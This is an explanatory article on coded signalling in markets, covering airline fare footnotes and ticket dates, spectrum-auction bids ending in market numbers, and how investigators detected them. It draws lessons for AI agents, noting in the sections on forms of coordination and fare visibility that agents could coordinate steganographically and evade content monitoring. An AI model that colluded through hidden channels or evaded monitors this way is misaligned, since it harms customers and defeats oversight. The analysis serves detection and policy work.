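# Coded signalling in machine-readable markets and what it teaches about hidden communication between AI agents

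## What coded signalling is and why firms need it

Coded signalling is the practice of passing information to a competitor through a part of a price, bid or offer that officially has another purpose or none. For example, in a US auction of radio licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, the telephone company US West bid $313,378 for a licence covering Waterloo, Iowa. The last three digits, 378, were the auction's number for Rochester, Minnesota, where US West and a company called McLeod had been outbidding each other. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, read the digits as a message to McLeod that US West was bidding on Waterloo in retaliation for McLeod's bids on Rochester. They present this as a hypothesis about a pattern and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

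The auction was a machine-readable market, in which firms file prices, bids or offers as structured data that rivals' computers can read and sort. The fields in this data tend to leave firms some freedom in what they enter. A company willing to pay roughly $313,000 for a licence, for example, doesn't much care what the last three digits are. A firm can use that freedom to send a coded signal, which is information for a rival carried in a part of a filing that has another official purpose or none.

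In computer security, a covert channel is a route for information that nobody designed for communication. The last digits of a bid fit that description well. Steganography is the related craft of hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent. US West's message was barely hidden, since the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran the auction, showed every bidder the amount of each bid and the name behind it after every round. The message was shielded because the bid was also valid. An overseer using content monitoring, which means reading messages and judging them by their contents, would have seen an offer of $313,378 for Waterloo and had no reason to object.

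Economists also speak of cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. The three digits come close, because choosing them could change the bid by at most $999, about a third of one percent. But the bid itself was binding, since a company left holding the high bid had to buy the licence or pay a penalty for withdrawing. Attaching the nearly free message to a binding bid helped make the message credible.

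### The three tasks of coordination

Firms may not need signals like this to keep prices high. Two petrol stations on opposite corners of a remote crossroads, for example, can see each other's prices. Each knows that the other will match a price cut within the hour, so neither has much to gain by cutting first. Prices can stay above the competitive level without any agreement because each firm watches and anticipates the other. This is tacit coordination, which many economists and judges call tacit collusion.

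Cramton and Schwartz give an auction version from earlier work by Ausubel and Cramton. Two bidders compete for two identical items. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount drawn at random between 0 and 100 that the other bidder doesn't know. The price rises from zero, and the auction stops as soon as the bidders together want no more than two items.

Suppose one bidder has already cut back to a single item, the price is *p*, and the other bidder values each item at *v*. Settling for one item now earns the second bidder *v* − *p* for certain. Holding out for both means letting the price climb until the rival gives up, which is profitable only if the rival's value is below *v*. The expected gain from holding out is (*v* − *p*)² / (100 − *p*), which is the certain gain multiplied by (*v* − *p*) / (100 − *p*). That fraction is below one, so settling is better. For example, a bidder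 with a value of 60 at a price of zero chooses between a sure 60 and an expected 36. Both bidders can work this out, so under fairly standard assumptions about what they believe of each other, both cut back immediately without sending any message. Each takes one item and the seller gets nothing.

This works because there is really only one way for two bidders to share two identical items. The real auction had 1,479 licences in 493 markets, and 153 registered bidders with different budgets and existing networks. Cramton and Schwartz think it unlikely that such bidders could see a simple rule for who should take what. In their view, bidders used signals to work out the split, showing rivals which licences they most wanted and which they would give up.

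In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the Department of Justice described the general problem while explaining its settlement with a group of US airlines over their shared fare database. Competitors who want to keep prices high have to settle on terms, detect deviations, and make them unprofitable by punishing them, and each task is harder when there are thousands of prices.

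Settling on terms is hard because there is no obvious price to converge on. An airline sold many different fares on each of thousands of city pairs and changed them constantly. Each airline also preferred high fares on routes from its own hub cities, where it had the most customers. An airline could raise a fare and wait to see who followed, but it would lose passengers while it waited. It could avoid that loss by filing a fare to go on sale at a future date. It could then watch the reaction and withdraw the fare, and it had no obligation to sell at that fare when the date came, so the filing was close to pure cheap talk. Shared labels on fares also let airlines propose trading an increase on one airline's favourite routes for an increase on another's.

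Airlines could spot deviations from the understood price quickly, because they have to publish their fares widely to sell tickets. Interpreting the deviations was harder. A sudden cut on one route might be a rival cheating on the understood price or punishing someone else for cheating, and the two look the same from the outside. An airline that mistakes a punishment for fresh cheating will retaliate, and then prices fall for everyone. The department argued that a label on the fare cut removed this risk by identifying the cut as a punishment.

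Punishment has a similar weakness, because it changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows what it is being punished for. The same department made this point about the radio licences in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998), a case against another bidder in the same auction. A company that bids on a rival's licence may have wanted it all along, may have spotted a bargain, or may just need to stay active enough to keep its right to bid later. It may also be trying to raise the rival's costs or warn the rival off something else. From a bare bid, the rival can't tell which motive applies, but it very nearly can if the bid includes three digits that identify another market.

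Firms can still coordinate without codes. The department accepted that some coordination among airlines was inevitable given the structure of the industry, but claimed that the database made it more frequent and more successful. Cramton and Schwartz likewise describe bids that contained no coded number but whose retaliatory meaning was clear from the context. A code is best thought of as a way to make coordination more precise, which helps most when there are many prices and each move could be read in many ways.

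### Agreement and parallel conduct

Under competition law in the United States and Europe, whether high prices are illegal depends on how firms came to charge them. Section 1 of the US *Sherman Act* of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A company that breaks this law now faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Article 101 of the European Union's treaty prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, including agreements to fix prices. It also prohibits a wider category of conduct called "concerted practices". Both laws plainly cover explicit agreement on prices, meaning an understanding that the firms reached by communicating.

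Parallel pricing without an agreement is generally lawful. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which a few firms come to charge high prices because they recognise their shared interests. Similarly, in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), a case about wood pulp producers, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves that firms acted in concert only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation" for it. Firms keep the right to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or seem likely to do.

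It's hard to see what else a court could order, because the owner of a petrol station can't ignore the prices posted across the road when setting their own.

But high prices alone don't show whether firms broke this rule, because they can come from a secret deal or from firms watching one another. Investigators had to show communication. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court observed that firms without express coordination must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals", which rivals easily misread. A code is attractive to firms because it is less ambiguous, but that clarity also gives investigators evidence. If US West had bid $313,000 for Waterloo, it would have been much harder to argue that the bid was about Rochester.

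It is not entirely clear whether a coded signal amounts to an agreement. One part of the airline complaint alleged outright price-fixing agreements, which are illegal under US law regardless of their effects. The other part alleged that the airlines ran their database in a way that helped them coordinate "short of price fixing", a charge that requires a court to weigh harms against benefits. In the Omnipoint case, the Department of Justice alleged that bidders had used codes to reach an agreement. Cramton and Schwartz classed the signalling in that auction as tacit collusion, while noting that their definition doesn't match the legal ones. The airlines and Omnipoint all settled without a trial and without admitting anything, so no court in those cases decided whether the signals amounted to an agreement.

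Coded signalling is probably easier to challenge under European law. The European Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of a full agreement but "knowingly substitutes" practical cooperation for the risks of competition. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the treaty as prohibiting even indirect contact that reveals a firm's planned conduct to a competitor, if the aim or effect is to distort normal competition. Its reasons closely match the three tasks. Exchanging sensitive information lets firms signal what they want from each other, reach a common understanding, and know "when to retaliate and against whom".

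### Three forms of coordination

Firms can coordinate in plain words. For example, one manager tells another that fares should go up on Monday, and the other agrees. This case is easy for both the law and content monitoring if someone has a record of the conversation.

Firms can also coordinate through a private convention, a shared rule for reading a signal. Outsiders who don't know the rule see only the message's innocent surface meaning. The firms don't need to meet beforehand to settle the rule, so an investigator may find no meeting and no codebook. According to the Department of Justice, Omnipoint's rival NextWave saw market numbers at the end of Omnipoint's bids and understood the offer. Every bidder had access to the market numbers, and NextWave could work out what they meant from the context. If a competitor can guess a convention, an outsider can eventually guess it too, which is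 roughly how these codes came to light.

Firms can instead coordinate through incentives, without sending any message, like the petrol stations and the two bidders in the auction example. The only possible evidence is then in what the firms charge and how they react to one another.

The boundary between a private convention and bare incentives is blurry in practice. A bid that punishes a rival without a coded number in its digits is a real and costly move in the auction, and it may also be a message that the rival reads correctly. The Department of Justice later advised the FCC that code bids were only one way for bidders to convey their intentions. Recognising one code therefore does not rule out coordination by other means.

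AI agents that trade and negotiate raise the same question. An agent here is a program built around a large language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with the agents of customers, suppliers and strangers. One failure they list is steganographic coordination that evades monitoring. The natural safeguard is to log the agents' messages and read them, which is again content monitoring. It should work on plain words, but it may miss a private convention, and it can't detect coordination that arises from incentives alone, without any messages. Firms also remain legally exposed when they delegate to software. The European Commission treats a pricing algorithm much like an employee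 and holds the firm liable for what it does. The comparison looks weakest on intent, since it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend to collude. Reid and colleagues therefore use "colluding" only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects. Cramton and Schwartz did something similar with human bidders, because they had only the record of the bids.

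## The airline fare database case

On December 21, 1992, the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which ran their shared fare database. The airlines were American, United, Delta, Northwest, USAir, Continental, Trans World (TWA) and Alaska. The department alleged that they had negotiated fare increases with one another through the entries they filed in the database. A speaker from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later called it the first case in cyberspace about price fixing between direct competitors.

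United and USAir settled on the day of the complaint, and the other six airlines and ATP settled in March 1994. The case never went to trial, so most of the evidence about the alleged code comes from the department's papers and the company documents it chose to quote.

### What a fare filing contained

ATP belonged to a group of airlines that included all eight defendants, and several defendants had seats on its board. It collected fares from virtually every US airline and sent the combined data back to the airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used to look up fares and book seats. Airlines submitted fare changes at least once every weekday.

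The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), which US law requires the department to file with a proposed settlement, describes the fare format. Each fare had a dollar amount and a code, such as "F" for first class or "Y" for full coach. It also had rules, such as how far ahead a passenger had to buy, and routings, which could limit the fare to people connecting through a particular hub.

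An airline could attach up to two footnotes to any fare. Each footnote had a short label, called a designator, such as "A" or "32", and typically held dates. The first ticket date was the day the airline planned to start selling the fare, and the last ticket date was the day it planned to stop. Separate travel dates limited when the passenger could fly, so an airline could sell winter trips to Florida in the summer.

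Ticket dates were not binding. According to the Department of Justice, many of the daily changes affected only the footnotes. An airline would add, postpone or remove a ticket date, or swap one designator for another, without changing the fare customers paid.

Designators gave airlines even more freedom. An airline could file several footnotes with identical dates under different designators, or file a designator for an empty footnote. It could therefore use designators to mark a group of fares for reasons unrelated to the ticket's terms, much as US West could choose the last three digits of its bid.

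Filing fares in advance began innocently as a regulatory requirement and continued after the regulation ended. When the government regulated the industry, it at one time required airlines to file fare changes early so that regulators could review and reject them. The Department of Justice acknowledged this requirement in a letter to a member of the public, which it printed with its reply to comments on the second settlement in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994).

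### Who could see the pattern

Airlines and travel agents both received fare changes from ATP but saw very different things. The airlines used their own or a contractor's software to turn ATP's data into detailed daily reports. These reports covered all routes at once and sorted the changes in various ways, including by ticket date and footnote designator.

A travel agent's reservation system showed fares for one city pair (an origin and a destination) at a time, usually for a specific flight on a given day, and never showed the designators. Agents also had little reason to look for patterns, because their job was to sell tickets to individual customers.

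Suppose an airline filed fare increases on 300 routes, all with designator 32 and the same first ticket date. A rival's pricing staff would see a single proposal covering all 300. A travel agent who looked up one of the routes would see a fare, perhaps with a date attached, and could not tell that it was linked to 299 others.

The department therefore described the exchange as "essentially private", even though ATP distributed the data widely. An overseer who checked the fares one by one would have been in the same position as the travel agent, because each filing was a valid entry and the message was in the links between them. Someone who reads AI agents' messages one at a time could likewise miss a link between them.

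### How airlines negotiated an increase

In a typical negotiation the department described to the court, Airline A wants to raise leisure fares on several hundred routes. It files the higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks ahead and puts a last ticket date on the existing fares they would replace. It also puts the same footnote designator on the whole group. Customers keep buying tickets at the old fares and notice nothing, but every rival's next report shows which fares Airline A wants to raise, by how much, and from what day.

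The rivals respond with their own filings. An airline that agrees files the same increase on the same routes with the same first ticket date. An airline that prefers a smaller increase files that as a counterproposal, also with a future date. Airlines can add or remove routes in the same way, and they can trade. For example, Airline B might accept increases it dislikes on two routes if Airline A does the same on two others.

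If the date gets close and some airlines still disagree, the others postpone it, sometimes repeatedly over several weeks. The Department of Justice quoted an internal document in which a Continental employee explained that an airline could delay the new fares "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

The airlines also pressured holdouts. If a holdout wanted a smaller increase or none, the others filed reduced fares on routes important to it and offered to withdraw them once it agreed. If it wanted to raise fares on fewer routes, the others refused to raise any until it accepted the whole package.

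The negotiation ended when all the significant competitors had filed the same fares with the same first ticket date. On that date, they all withdrew the old fares and started selling the new ones, so no airline had to charge more than its rivals for even a day.

Airlines could end discounts in much the same way, by putting matching last ticket dates on the fares they wanted to withdraw. This was harder if only one airline was offering the discount, because its rivals had nothing to give up in return. The 1992 statement describes creating a "tradeable" discount as a way around this. The objecting airline put a low fare on one of the discounter's most profitable routes, with a last ticket date a few days away. To show that the two discounts were linked, it could copy the dollar amount and fare code of the one it disliked, and mark its own with a designator that it used on no other fare with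 that date. It could then offer to withdraw the new discount if the other airline withdrew the old one.

### Dallas, Chicago and Atlanta

The department's most detailed example involved American and Delta in April 1989. American was offering discount fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both hubs for American. Delta noticed and decided to offer the discounts on all of its flights between the two cities, because demand for those flights was low. American wanted the discounts limited to a few flights, so it responded with three sets of filings.

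American matched Delta by extending the discounts to all of its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but gave those fares a last ticket date only a few days away. In a second filing, it limited the discounts to two flights and set a later day for their sale to begin. The Justice Department took these two filings to mean that American wanted the restricted discounts to replace the wider ones.

American then filed fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same dollar amounts, footnote designator and last ticket date as the Dallas–Chicago fares. The department read the match as American's offer to withdraw the Dallas–Atlanta fares if Delta restricted its discounts between Dallas and Chicago.

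A pricing employee at Delta noticed the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and filed new ones limited to two flights. American then withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. As a result, a round trip between Dallas and Chicago cost many travellers up to $138 more.

The department argued that the early withdrawal showed the last ticket date was meant for Delta rather than for customers. American had no obvious reason to end a real sale early just after Delta gave way. The withdrawal alone could also mean that American simply cut fares to hurt Delta and stopped when Delta did. But that wouldn't explain why American put the same designator on two different routes, or why it filed a two-flight version in advance that showed Delta what to do.

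### How the department read the filings

According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992), the suit followed an "intensive three-year investigation", which would have begun around the end of 1989. The announcement gave no reason for opening it.

Passengers and companies sued too. Marvin Shoob, the federal judge who handled the private suits, counted 21 complaints in *In re Domestic Air Transportation Antitrust Litigation* (1993), all from June 1990. By November 1990, the Multinational Monitor's *Names in the News* (1990) had reported the plaintiffs' allegation that airlines watched the database and signalled rivals, "sometimes within minutes", to restore their old fares. A rough description of the code was therefore public two years before the government sued.

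The passengers' lawyers may not have worked out the code independently, though. *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that their case was based on the department's investigation. It remains unclear whether investigators first noticed something odd in the fare data or heard about it from someone in the industry. The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy the method, because a code is much easier to confirm in a mass of data after someone has described it.

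Investigators compared the last ticket dates with when the airlines actually withdrew the fares. The dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases the fare was still available fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it before that date. None of the airlines had a consistent policy on how much notice to give. According to the department, the notice given depended on how long the airlines needed to reach agreement.

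A customer who relied on a ticket date would thus have been wrong slightly more often than right. This is good evidence that the dates served customers badly, but weaker evidence of negotiation, because an airline that sincerely plans an increase may also drop it when its rivals don't follow.

The footnote designators are harder to explain innocently. Customers and travel agents never saw them, so they can't have been meant to inform either group. Airlines didn't need them to group fares for administrative reasons, because a separate code, called a tag, identified fares that ATP should process together. An empty footnote contained no information about the fare. The department concluded that its designator served only to connect fares or to draw competitors' attention to them.

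Linked filings on different routes were further evidence. Two routes may have similar discounts by chance, but in the Dallas example the dollar amounts, designator and last ticket date all matched, and the second route was between two hubs of the airline that American was trying to influence.

The employees' documents provided evidence that the fare data couldn't. A pattern in the filings might show that one airline was trying to send a message, but not that anyone had understood it. The Delta employee's note showed that the recipient had inferred from the matching amounts and footnotes that the filing was retaliation. The Continental document showed that at least one person at an airline thought of first ticket dates as a way to secure rivals' cooperation.

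### The size of the alleged overcharge

The government identified more than fifty agreements covering hundreds of city pairs, from busy business routes like New York–Chicago to small leisure routes like Klamath Falls, Oregon, to Tampa, Florida. Jonathan Baker, an economist who gave a written declaration for the department, studied 29 of the 400 markets affected by one agreement. He estimated that passengers in those 29 markets paid at least $11 million more than they would have without it, or about $380,000 per market on average. The 29 markets may not have been typical, so multiplying that average by 400 would not give a reliable total.

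The press reported much larger totals than Baker's estimate, which is narrower but better supported. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1994 that investigators put the overcharge at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The Deseret News' *Airlines to Settle Price-Fixing Charges* gave that figure in its first sentence, but further down it gave half a billion dollars for the same years. The department used neither total in its 1994 statement to the court. Even the higher one would have been only about one percent of sales, since the industry took in roughly $40 billion a year.

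### Two charges with different burdens

The complaint's two counts covered different conduct. The price-fixing count alleged that, from April 1988 to at least May 1990, the airlines had reached specific agreements to raise fares, end discounts and tighten restrictions. Such agreements are illegal "per se", meaning regardless of their effects. Anne Bingaman, who headed the department's antitrust division in 1994, compared the filings to conversations over the telephone or in hotel rooms, and called the conduct "price fixing, plain and simple".

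The count against the system covered the period from April 1988 to the date of the complaint and alleged that the airlines had agreed to create and operate ATP in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. The government would probably have found it easier to prove an agreement on this count, because the airlines owned ATP jointly. The dispute would have been about whether the ticket dates and designators did more harm than good, which is the test under the "rule of reason".

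This count was important for the remedy because it challenged the system itself. The department could therefore ask for changes to the data fields without showing that every use of a field had led to an agreement. If the airlines had only abused a sound system, an order to stop making agreements would have been enough.

The department chose a civil case over a criminal one. Roger Fones, the official responsible for it, gave two reasons in the letter printed with the department's reply to comments. The department mainly wanted to stop the practice, and the history of advance filing would have made it considerably harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices. In a civil case the government only had to show that a violation was more likely than not, and Fones was confident that it "could easily have met that burden at trial".

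### The airlines' defence

All the airlines denied wrongdoing. American held out against the first settlement because it believed its pricing was legal and because it couldn't tell which similar practices the settlement would also prohibit. It agreed to settle in 1994, still denying the charges, to avoid the burden and expense of litigation.

Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield (1997) make the fullest economic argument on the airlines' side in *Communication among Competitors*. Carlton had worked as a consultant to the airlines. The three argue that courts should not treat such communication as illegal per se, because much of it also helps customers. An airline can't tell customers its current fares electronically without telling competitors too, since a competitor can always pose as a customer. Rivals can then match each other's fares, like the two petrol stations, but a ban on publishing fares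 would leave customers worse informed.

Carlton and colleagues accept that an airline loses less by being the first to propose an increase if it can announce the fare in advance. If one airline announces a $300 fare that takes effect in four weeks and another announces $290, the first can come down to $290 before losing any sales. But airlines also announced future fares on routes where they had no competitors, so Carlton and colleagues infer that the announcements must benefit customers, for instance by letting them plan ahead.

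The monopoly routes are a fair challenge to the department's claim that ticket dates had little or no value to consumers. They don't show that the dates were valuable enough to justify the harm, and they don't help explain the designators. Carlton and colleagues largely concede the point about messages that only rivals could interpret. They would still have a court examine the effects, but they think the practice probably injured consumers and was unreasonable if the allegations were accurate. The remaining disagreement is mainly about fares that customers could also see.

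The private suits also ended in a settlement. The airlines provided $50 million in cash and travel certificates with a face value of $408 million, which Shoob valued together at between $254 million and $356 million. He stressed that the settlement did not establish liability, and wrote that the passengers had a "slim chance of recovery" if they continued the litigation. His assessment is hard to reconcile with Fones's confidence, although the two cases differed. The passengers alleged a broad agreement not to compete on any route to or from the defendants' hubs, and they wanted damages.

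### What the settlements prohibited

Both government settlements were consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties agree to without a trial. Neither contained an admission or a finding that anyone had broken the law. The second decree extended nearly the same terms to the remaining six airlines, added limits on ATP, and was to last ten years. The court entered it on August 10, 1994, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004), a list of filings that also includes a 2004 contempt settlement with American.

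Six prohibitions applied to the airlines. One banned agreeing fares with another airline by any means, which the Sherman Act already prohibited. The other five covered the ways an airline might send a message.

The most important of these banned all first ticket dates, most last ticket dates, and any other information about planned fares. Every fare in the database now had to be on sale. ATP accepted a matching ban on distributing any fare with a first ticket date. The wording was broad enough to cover substitutes, such as using press releases or travel dates to negotiate specific increases.

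Airlines could also no longer show one another their tags, or any similar device for linking fares, and ATP could not pass tags on. The department seems to have expected airlines to move the code to another field. Its example was an airline attaching an arbitrary but unique travel date to fares on different routes to connect them.

Another ban covered fares "intended solely to communicate" an airline's plans. Without it, an airline could have filed a higher fare next to an otherwise identical lower one and waited for rivals to copy the higher one. The higher fare would technically be on sale, but customers would have no reason to buy it. ATP had no equivalent duty, presumably because it had no way to judge an airline's intentions.

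The decree also barred airlines from publishing two designators for footnotes with the same contents, or a designator for an empty footnote, and barred ATP from distributing them.

The last ban limited fare codes to the class of the fare and the terms of sale or travel. The department's example of a violation was a code with letters that identify a rival airline. Northwest had already promised in its 1991 settlement with the passengers that, for five years, its fare codes would not include letters that an outsider could recognise as identifying another airline.

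ATP also accepted two limits on timing. It could not show airlines a fare change before sending it to the reservation systems, and it could not knowingly show them changes more often than at least one of those systems updated its fares. Otherwise the airlines might have exchanged several rounds of proposals between public updates.

The decree still let an airline use a last ticket date if it advertised the end of the sale in general media or by mass mailing, so that a meaningful number of likely customers would hear about it. The airline had to keep a copy or transcript of the advertisement for three years. The second decree also let airlines match a competitor's sale, including its end date, on the same route or one nearby.

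Airlines could still make general public statements about future fares, provided they gave no effective dates and no amounts or rules for particular routes. For example, an airline could say that it expected fares to rise because its costs were rising. The department thought such statements were too vague to help airlines coordinate. That judgement is relevant to what airline executives later said on earnings calls.

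### The public comments

Before approving a settlement like this, a US judge has to decide whether it is in the public interest, and the public has sixty days to comment. The decree with United and USAir drew more than 700 comments, and the overwhelming majority opposed it. According to Judge Stanley Harris's summary in *United States v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993), travel agents, consumer groups, individual travellers and a committee of the House of Representatives feared that customers would lose useful warning of fare changes. The airlines that were still fighting the case added that the decree would raise advertising costs and put small airlines at a disadvantage.

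The government replied that the dates changed too often for customers to rely on them, and that airlines could protect customers in other ways, such as by guaranteeing a fare. It also had evidence from airlines that were already following most of the terms. United, USAir and American had been doing so since early 1993, as had Southwest and America West, which weren't defendants. About nine months later, there was little sign of harm to those airlines or to travel agents.

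Harris thought both positions had "surface merit" and found it difficult to predict which would prove correct. He approved the decree because the law required him to give weight to the government's judgement. He wrote that whether the government could have proved its case at trial was irrelevant to his decision.

Only one person commented on the second decree. Michael London, a traveller from Texas who owned shares in one of the airlines, wrote that his travel agent used to search the system for lower fares due to start later, and that he planned his trips around them. Fones replied that airlines could still publish different fares for different travel dates, as long as customers could buy them immediately. London's letter suggests that advance notice helped some people, and Fones did not answer this point directly but only repeated that the dates were unreliable.

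### What airlines could still do

Before American settled, its lawyer, Michael Doyle, asked the department about several practices that resembled the banned ones. His January 1994 letter, which the department confirmed and put on the court record, shows the new boundary between permitted and banned practices.

In one scenario, Airline A files a 10 percent increase at noon on Friday, and the fares go on sale that afternoon. On Saturday, Airline B files a 5 percent increase on the same routes. Airline A withdraws its increase on Sunday, and Airline B withdraws its increase too. The following Friday, Airline A raises its fares by 5 percent, Airline B matches it on Saturday, and both increases stay. This sequence is a proposal, a counterproposal and an acceptance. The department answered that the decree allowed the sequence, even if it became a regular pattern.

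Doyle also asked about retaliation on another route. Airline A offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to Airline B. Airline B matches it and also offers $101 on a route that matters to Airline A. After a day, Airline B withdraws both fares, and Airline A then withdraws its own. This closely resembles the Dallas exchange, but without the footnotes and ticket dates. The department said it had no present intention to challenge this conduct either.

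The department's reason was that customers could actually buy these fares. An airline that raised its fares on Friday risked losing sales for at least a day, whereas filing a fare with a future first ticket date had put no sales at risk. The department accepted that fares customers could buy might involve some communication. It had banned communication without that risk, but still allowed messages that an airline could send only by changing what customers paid.

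Weekends made the risk fairly small, because few people bought tickets then. In March 1994, Tom Parsons, editor of an air fare magazine, told the Los Angeles Times that airlines were using weekend increases as a loophole. Carlton and colleagues pointed out that airlines could also replace advance announcements by trying a higher fare on a handful of seats and extending it to the rest if rivals followed. They thought this would work so well that banning advance announcements alone would achieve little. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), Amalia Miller used fare data to test whether the case had lowered prices.

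## Codes in numbers: spectrum bids and Nasdaq quotes

Airlines could hide signals in footnotes and ticket dates. Bidders in the US radio licence auction of 1996–97 entered little except a dollar amount, so some of them put signals in the amount. Dealers on Nasdaq, an electronic US stock market, had even less room for a signal because they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. They allegedly had a convention of avoiding half of those eighths.

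### How the auction worked

The FCC offered three licences, D, E and F, in each of 493 markets. The three covered equal amounts of spectrum and were close substitutes, except that only smaller companies could bid for F licences, and many of those companies got discounts or cheap loans from the FCC if they won. All 1,479 licences were open for bidding at the same time. In each round a company could bid on any licence within its allowance. Bids had to be in whole dollars and beat the standing high bid by a set minimum, typically 5 to 15 percent. The FCC then published every bid with the bidder's name and the time. The auction ended only when a full round passed without a new bid, after about 275 rounds over nearly five months.

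The FCC published so much because the technology was new and nobody knew what the licences were worth. Seeing rivals' bids helped each company correct its own estimate. According to the D.C. Circuit's *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), a federal appeals court ruling on the auction, the FCC knew beforehand that open rounds might help bidders enforce a deal they had made elsewhere. But it did not foresee that they could make the deal through the bids themselves.

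Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, explain how auction designers could miss this. A designer who assumes that bidders are simply competing has no reason to think about the last three digits of a bid. Bidders quickly noticed that they could use those digits to signal, and according to Marshall and Marx, they had already done so in an earlier FCC auction, for the A and B licences.

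### US West and McLeod, round by round

US West's bid of $313,378 for Waterloo was part of a longer fight over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. The table shows the bids that Cramton and Schwartz report for Rochester and two of the Iowa markets involved.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 46 | US West $568,000 | | |
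| 52 | McLeod $689,000 | | |
| 55 | US West $723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T $371,000 | |

McLeod had held Waterloo and Marshalltown undisturbed since round 24. In round 59, US West outbid McLeod for both Rochester and Waterloo. McLeod won Waterloo back at once, but had to bid $58,000 more than before. It bid for Rochester again in round 62. Two rounds later, US West outbid McLeod for Rochester and Marshalltown, again using a bid ending in 378 for Marshalltown. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for an extra $13,000 and never bid on Rochester again.

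US West did the same in Cedar Rapids, Davenport and Iowa City. In a separate fight over Salem, Oregon, it punished a company called MVI in 14 markets, from Juneau, Alaska, to Green Bay, Wisconsin.

A bidder who punishes a rival by bidding on its licence may end up winning that licence, so the best target is one that the rival clearly wants and holds at a low price, with nobody else bidding for it. Waterloo fitted this description well in round 59, although AT&T later outbid McLeod there.

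The code didn't work immediately. McLeod bid again after the first coded message, and Rochester's price rose 21 percent between rounds 59 and 64. Cramton and Schwartz still count the exchange as a success for US West because the company won the licence it wanted.

### NorthCoast's retaliation without a code

A company called NorthCoast got a similar result without naming a market. It was competing with NextWave for the F licence in Canton, Ohio. NextWave bid $680,000 in round 158, NorthCoast bid $748,011 in round 159, and NextWave bid $861,000 in round 160.

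In round 161, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, instead of bidding for Canton. NextWave had held Harrisburg since round 56 with a bid of $1,217,000. It took Harrisburg back in round 162 for $1,473,000, which was $256,000 more than its earlier bid. NorthCoast then bid $947,011 for Canton, and NextWave did not contest it.

NorthCoast ended many of its bids with the digits 011 as a kind of signature, not a code, so NextWave had to infer the meaning of the Harrisburg bid from its timing. NextWave had just outbid NorthCoast in one market, and NorthCoast had immediately bid against it in another where NorthCoast had shown no recent interest. Cramton and Schwartz call this a retaliating bid, or a code bid if the last digits also identify the relevant market.

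### Searching 23,157 bids

It is easy to recognise these exchanges once someone has laid the right rounds side by side. To find them in the complete record of 23,157 bids, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program that treated each bid in turn as a possible retaliation. It kept a bid only if all of the following were true:

- The bidder had not bid on any licence in that market in the previous ten rounds.
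- The company it displaced had displaced it from some other licence in the previous two rounds.
- The bidder had also bid for that other licence within two rounds of the suspected retaliation.

None of these rules uses the last digits of a bid. The program searched for a motive and a response, so it could find NorthCoast's bid as easily as US West's. Cramton and Schwartz could also look for codes more directly, by checking bids that ended in a number from 1 to 493. They ignored 1,551 bids ending in 1 because bidders often added a dollar to beat a rival who might bid the minimum in the same round.

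The program returned 1,397 candidates from rounds 10 to 40. Cramton and Schwartz set these aside because they thought few real contests were settled that early, and examined the 559 candidates from later rounds by hand. They rejected a candidate if the bidder had been interested in the market on and off throughout the auction, or had punished once, failed, and not tried again. They also rejected it if a third company had recently been bidding on the licence targeted by the bid, since the victim then had no secure hold on that licence. When two companies were fighting over several markets at once, Cramton and Schwartz counted a bid as retaliation only if its digits included a market number.

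They describe this stage as subjective and say they probably couldn't list every factor they used. It left 37 confirmed bouts, in which bidders punished rivals on 75 licences. Human reading clearly ruled out most of the program's candidates, but the program's accuracy isn't 37 out of 559, because a bout can contain many bids and some of the coded bids came from before round 40.

Bidders used codes in 23 of the 37 bouts and won the licence they wanted in 12 of those (52 percent). Without codes, they won in 7 of 14 (50 percent). A win here means placing the winning bid on the contested licence within five rounds of the retaliation. The similar rates suggest that the digits added little once a rival could see the punishment.

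The comparison is rough, though. With so few bouts, only a very large difference would have stood out. The hand checks also removed some uncoded retaliations that worked after a single bid, because the rival's retreat could have been a coincidence. Cramton and Schwartz think this may be their most serious omission. It probably makes uncoded retaliation look less successful than it was.

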